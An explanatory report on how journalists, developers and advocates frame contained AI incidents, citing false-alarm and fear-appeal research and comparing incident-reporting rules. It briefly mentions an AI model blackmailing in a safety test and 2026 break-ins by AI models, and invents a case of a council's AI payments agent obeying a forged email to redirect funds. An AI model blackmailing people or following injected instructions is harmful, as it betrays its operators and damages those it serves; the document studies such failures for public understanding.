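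For Bertha, 42% left home. For Fran, after one false alarm, 60% did. Dow also reported that 76% did the same thing both times. If all three figures describe the same people, about 21% left only for Fran and about 3% left only for Bertha. In that case, the first false alarm discouraged at most about one in 14 of those who left for Bertha from leaving for Fran. Asked about a future hurricane, 21% said they wouldn't leave, most often because they believed their homes were safe. Only a few of them blamed earlier false alarms.

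Fran was the stronger storm, which could have hidden some loss of trust. Someone who felt foolish about fleeing Bertha might have ignored another storm of the same strength but still fled a worse one. Although residents still left, Dow reported a significant fall in officials' credibility, and residents described the Weather Channel as a more reliable source than the governor's office.

Other research did find that false alarms reduce compliance. Insurance Journal's *How 'Crying Wolf' in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) covered one such study, by Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn, which also found that people were more likely to trust and obey warnings of snowstorms and icy roads that included a probability. That makes sense, because a forecaster who gives a 30% chance of ice can be right even though no ice forms seven times out of ten, while one who says that ice is coming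 will seem wrong each of those times.

The number of false alarms may also matter, since the South Carolina study covered only one pair of storms. *Hurricane fatigue* (2026), a report from the Orlando television station WKMG, quoted mental health experts who think that repeated threats wear Floridians down until some ignore evacuation orders, but the experts offered no measurements.

All of this research concerns honest false alarms, in which forecasters believed their warnings but the storm changed course. The weather studies don't test exaggeration, which could do more damage because people who learn that someone knowingly overstated a risk have a reason to distrust that person as well as the forecast.

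Nobody seems to have published a cry-wolf study about AI, in which people hear a warning, see it come to nothing and then hear another. The nearest evidence is from Hou and colleagues. The alarming articles that lowered their readers' confidence in safety testing included Anthropic's write-up of the blackmail test, even though testing had uncovered the blackmail. Those readers also described a chatbot in more human-like terms, so stories that ascribe motives to AI may lead readers to do the same. Neither result shows how people react after a warning comes to nothing.

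It may also be harder to cry wolf about AI than about a storm, because a hurricane forecast proves right or wrong within days, while most warnings about AI have no date by which they would plainly have failed. Disappointment would instead build up through looser comparisons, like the sceptics' remark that GPT-5.5 had come out and nothing terrible had happened. That remark would give people reason to feel misled if they had heard that disaster was weeks away, but not if they had heard that Mythos Preview could *eventually* make attacks easier.

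## How could advocates, journalists and developers describe a contained incident?

Many of the misleading accounts of the blackmail test and the 2026 break-ins went wrong by leaving something out. A writer can guard against such omissions by answering the same seven questions about every contained incident, in an order that suits readers who stop early.

1. What happened? A full account says what the AI system did, to whom, and whether this was a real event or a test. Alarming retellings of test findings are the likeliest to lose the last part.
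2. What stopped it? The answer names the barrier, person or coincidence that ended the failure, and any safeguards that had already failed. Resilience framing tends to drop the coincidence and the earlier failures, and vulnerability framing tends to drop the barrier.
3. Would the same thing stop it again? A filter that is still running probably would, and a phone fault wouldn't. Resilience accounts usually leave readers to assume that the answer is yes.
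4. What harm could realistically have followed? Resilience accounts often stop at "nobody was hurt", while vulnerability accounts go straight to the worst case. The likely loss is missing from both.
5. How often do such failures occur? Readers need the number of failures and the number of occasions on which one could have happened. Vulnerability framing usually drops both. Companies sometimes give a rate, but a large enough denominator makes almost any failure look rare.
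6. What does nobody know yet? Both framings tend to drop this, because doubt weakens either message.
7. What are people doing about it? Vulnerability accounts often leave out a repair. Resilience accounts mention repairs readily, but may not say whether anyone has finished them.

One would expect these tendencies from the aim of each framing, but nobody seems to have counted how often they appear in real accounts.

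Answering the second question also requires that somebody kept a record. An article on Apolitical, a site for public servants, recommends recording which safeguard failed, which one held, and whether staff felt free to speak up about the problem. One of its examples is Draft One, software that writes police reports from body-camera audio. Police agencies can choose whether to keep the AI's original draft. If they don't, an error that an officer corrects may leave no trace in the finished report.

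### One incident told three ways

Here is an invented incident at an English county council, told first as resilience only:

> A bank's security checks have stopped an attempt to steal £1.9 million from the county council. The thief sent a forged email asking the council's AI payments agent to send a care-home company's money to a new account. The bank noticed the unfamiliar account and blocked the payment automatically. Council staff then cancelled several smaller payments before they went out. The council lost nothing, and the care homes received everything they were owed. The council has since tightened its procedures.

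Then as vulnerability only:

> An AI agent that pays a county council's suppliers nearly sent £500,000 of public money to a thief. It followed instructions in a forged email and redirected payments meant for a care-home company that looks after 430 elderly people. Nobody at the council had to approve the change. The money would have gone out on Monday if the banks hadn't been closed for a bank holiday.

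And in full:

> A forged email led the county council's AI payments agent to redirect £2.4 million owed to a care-home company. The bank blocked £1.9 million because it blocks any large payment to a new account. The other payments, totalling £500,000, were too small to trigger that check, and a clerk caught them only because a bank holiday delayed them. The council lost nothing. It has checked 60 of the agent's 340 other account changes this year and found one more error. Staff now phone suppliers before any account change.

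Every sentence in all three accounts is true. The first account mentions the smaller payments but makes cancelling them sound routine. Its last sentence says that something changed but not what, so nobody could check it.

The second account uses the smaller sum because the larger one would have meant explaining what the bank did. Its final sentence is the worst choice in the three accounts. It makes readers likely to picture elderly people without care, but the council would still have owed the company its money, so the council would have borne the loss. Several unlikely things would have had to happen before the forged email led to a resident being neglected.

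The full account also had to leave some things out, including the residents and the fact that nobody had to approve the change. It briefly covers the third question. The bank's check applies to any large payment, so it should work next time. A bank holiday would protect a payment due on a random weekday about 3% of the time, since England has eight bank holidays in about 260 weekdays.

Both slanted accounts omit the most worrying fact, which is that more errors may remain. One error in 60 checked changes suggests about five more among the 280 that nobody has checked, though a sample that small is consistent with anything from none to about 25. An advocate could have made a better argument from this error rate than from the 430 residents.

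### Developers

A developer usually knows more than anyone else about what stopped a failure, but also has the most to lose by saying it was luck, because customers, investors, regulators and lawyers will read the statement. Developers also have legitimate reasons for saying little. Logs take days to read, the victim may want privacy, and a precise description of an attack can help someone repeat it.

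A company can reasonably publish two dated accounts of an incident. The first can be short, as long as it covers what happened, what seems to have stopped it and what the company doesn't know. Anthropic and OpenAI both deserve credit for publishing second accounts of the 2026 break-ins. But in its first account, Anthropic was too confident that the test set-up was mostly to blame. It should have listed that under the sixth question, as something it hadn't yet established.

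Several other habits would have helped in 2026. A statement should separate the safeguards that acted from those that would have acted if they had been running, ideally in different paragraphs. It should give the dates of the first warning sign and of when someone noticed the failure. If a barrier held, the statement should include how many others had already let the failure through. Any rate should count only the occasions when the failure was possible.

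A company's lawyers may object that describing an incident publicly amounts to a confession. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the European Commission has made clear that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, though the law firm adds that it remains to be seen whether this will hold in practice. That assurance covers reports to regulators, and a company can still expect people to quote its public statements in court.

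### What the rules ask developers to report

Some developers must now answer a few of the seven questions for regulators, mostly in private. The rules differ in what counts as an incident and in what developers must report about it.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, separates incidents from hazards. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, define an AI incident as an event in which an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to harm such as injury, damage to property or a violation of rights. A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. By these definitions, the council's lost weekend was a hazard, because the thief got nothing. The OECD's incident monitor also labelled the blackmail coverage a hazard, so readers can't tell from the word whether they are hearing about a narrow escape or a test finding.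 *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), by contrast, counts near misses as incidents.

The OECD framework is a template that governments can adopt. Seven of its 29 items are mandatory, including a description, the severity and the type of harm. No item directly covers what stopped the harm or how often such failures happen. Perset and colleagues wrote that further guidelines might be needed for causes and mitigations, which only some people can know.

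California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers only severe events. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), these include a catastrophic risk that materialises and a loss of control that causes death or injury. An analysis for the California Assembly puts the threshold for catastrophic risk at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Developers have 15 days to report an event, or 24 hours if the threat is imminent. The statute, as CounselStack reproduces it, requires reports to give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short and plain statement of what happened, and whether the event involved the developer's internal use of the model. A developer could provide all four without saying what ended the failure.

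The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for much more. Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the relevant part. The code is voluntary, but the AI Act behind it is binding. Companies that sign the code agree to report the chain of events behind a serious incident, the harm, the root cause, any safeguards that failed and what they are doing in response. The first report is due within two to 15 days, depending on the harm, with a limit of five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. Companies must also record which of this information they don't yet have.

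| Question | OECD framework | California's SB 53 | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened? | Yes | Yes, briefly | Yes, as a chain of events |
| What stopped it? | Only under optional "actions taken" | No | Not directly, but it asks which safeguards failed |
| Would the same thing stop it again? | No | No | Not directly |
| What harm could have followed? | Partly, through a severity scale that includes hazards | Not directly | No, only the harm that resulted |
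| How often do such failures occur? | No | No | Partly, through related patterns, which can include near misses |
| What does nobody know yet? | No | No | Yes |
| What are people doing about it? | Optional | No | Yes |

The OECD framework covers hazards and incidents of any severity, but California and the EU require reports only for events that count as serious, and contained incidents often won't. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported for Mission Local that California's SB 53 did not cover the first break-ins by AI models. The European position is less clear. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, argued that the Hugging Face attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubted that the Act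 had required OpenAI's report.

Both sets of rules are changing. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered California agencies to develop AI safety regulations (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*), and the state announced its next steps in November. New York and Illinois have passed their own reporting laws (AEI, 2026, *Regulating the Frontier*). On 2 August, the EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models, and on 24 August it sent its first formal requests for information (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By late November, the Commission had reportedly questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

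CalMatters (2025) reported that the incident reports companies file in California are exempt from public records requests, and companies may black out what they call trade secrets even in the copies that legislators see. The state will start producing its own report on the incidents in 2027. Until then, people outside government will mostly depend on what companies choose to publish and what journalists find out.

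### Journalists

A reporter covering a contained incident often has only a few hours, a company statement and no independent source to call. An editor may write the headline, which is all many people will read. The need to attract readers favours an alarming account, though a reporter short of time may simply repeat the company's calmer one.

Two paragraphs don't have room for all seven answers, so what happened and what stopped it should come first. What stopped it can often fit in the headline. "Bank holiday saved council £500,000 after fake email fooled AI agent" is 68 characters long, true and hard to ignore. It leaves out the bank's check, which the first paragraph can supply. "Bank foils £1.9m fraud on council" is also true but much less informative, because it omits the AI agent and the lucky timing of the bank holiday.

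On the first day, the reporter may not know what stopped the failure. They should then say so, because a wrong guess would lead readers to overestimate or underestimate the danger. The article could include the sentence "The council did not explain why the payments never went out."

A few questions to the company can get past a phrase like "our safeguards worked":

- What exactly stopped it, and had anyone put that there for the purpose?
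- What had already failed by then?
- How many times has the system done this job, and how many of those has anyone checked?

The answers may change, as Anthropic's did within six weeks. When they do, an outlet can publish a new article and also add the findings to the top of the original, because search engines and old links will keep sending people to the original.

### Advocates

An advocate wants people to do something, such as support a rule, and plain facts about a harmless event may make them less willing to do it. In Milan, news of the dry riverbed lowered people's sense of the risk. If the same thing happens with AI, an advocate who presents the facts evenly will leave some readers too relaxed. Stressing luck and how close the event came to causing harm would then make their beliefs more accurate. On this view, an account is fair if it leaves people with accurate beliefs, whether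 or not it gives each side equal space. The company will also publish the reassuring version itself, probably with more press staff than the advocate has.

This is a good argument if people start out reassured, but nobody has shown that they do about AI. People who had thought such failures rare should find the plain facts worrying enough, and extra emphasis could push them past what the evidence supports. The possible gain also looks modest, since the hurricane experiments are better evidence that vulnerability framing restores lost caution than that it raises caution above its original level.

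If an advocate tells only the second version of the council story, the council can reply that the bank stopped £1.9 million automatically. The advocate will then spend the rest of the interview explaining the omission.

Stressing vulnerability seems easier to justify when luck, rather than a barrier, prevented the harm, because the most alarming fact is then also the most informative one. In the council's story, as in many real incidents, a barrier stopped part of the harm and luck stopped the rest. Research on frightening messages suggests that both facts are useful to an advocate.

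### Do alarming messages work better with a remedy attached?

A fear appeal is a message that tries to persuade people by describing the harm they will suffer if they don't act. Campaigns against smoking and drunk driving often use fear appeals, and researchers have long argued about whether they backfire.

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined 248 samples totalling 27,372 people. Each study compared a frightening message with a milder one or with none. The frightening messages moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour towards what the message recommended by 0.29 standard deviations on average, enough to raise the share of a group above a given level of support from 50% to about 61%. The researchers found no conditions under which fear appeals reliably backfired.

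Frightening messages had about twice the average effect when they included an efficacy statement, which assures people that they can take the recommended action or that it will work (0.43 with the statement, 0.21 without). Making a message more frightening didn't seem to help beyond a certain point. In the 21 samples that allowed a comparison, highly frightening messages did no better than moderately frightening ones (a difference of −0.05, with a 95% interval from −0.34 to 0.24). That is a small set of studies, but it gives an advocate little reason to risk exaggerating.

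The gap between 0.43 and 0.21 comes from comparing different studies, and the messages with remedies may have been better in other ways. *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (Bigsby and Albarracín, 2022) reports a cleaner test, based on 19 comparisons, with 2,166 people, in which the same study had varied the efficacy information in frightening messages. The information raised intentions and behaviour by 0.79 standard deviations, a large effect. In the paper's main analysis of 158 comparisons, telling people that the action works helped, but telling them that they were capable of it made no detectable difference. This isn't an independent check, because Albarracín worked on both reviews and they share many studies.

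Most of these studies measured what people said they would do. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a 2024 review of 54 articles, found only one that had recorded whether people got vaccinated, and the fear appeal in that study made no difference. In *A meta-analysis of fear appeals*, Witte and Allen (2000) found that people reacted most defensively, for example by avoiding the subject, when they felt strong fear but had little sense of a remedy. This fits with Tannenbaum and colleagues' finding of no backfire, since a message can persuade some people while others turn away.

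These findings should be applied to AI with some care, because about 80% of Bigsby and Albarracín's comparisons concerned health, where people can protect themselves by getting a vaccine or a screening test. Only 13 of the 248 samples in the 2015 review dealt with the environment or society, the nearest category to AI policy. The average effect in those samples was 0.24, with an interval from 0.02 to 0.45. A resident can only press someone else to stop the council's agent from obeying forged emails, so the remedy offered to residents has to be a measure the council could adopt, with some reason to think it works.

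A contained incident often supplies that reason, because whatever barrier held is evidence that barriers can work. An advocate might write:

> A simple bank check stopped a thief from taking £1.9 million of your council's money. Only a bank holiday protected the other £500,000. Councils should have to phone a supplier before an AI agent changes where that supplier's payments go. You can ask your councillor whether yours does.

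This stresses vulnerability, and the council couldn't fairly complain about it. The last line asks for a one-time action. In the 2015 review, fear appeals that recommended a one-time action had about twice the effect of those that recommended a repeated one (0.43 against 0.21), although this again compares different studies.

The first sentence may persuade people that checks are worth demanding, or it may reassure them, as news of a harmless escape did in the flood and hurricane experiments. An advocate with a large mailing list could test this by sending half the list a version without that sentence and counting how many people in each half contact their councillor. If about 5% would normally do so, the test would need roughly 8,100 people per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 6%.
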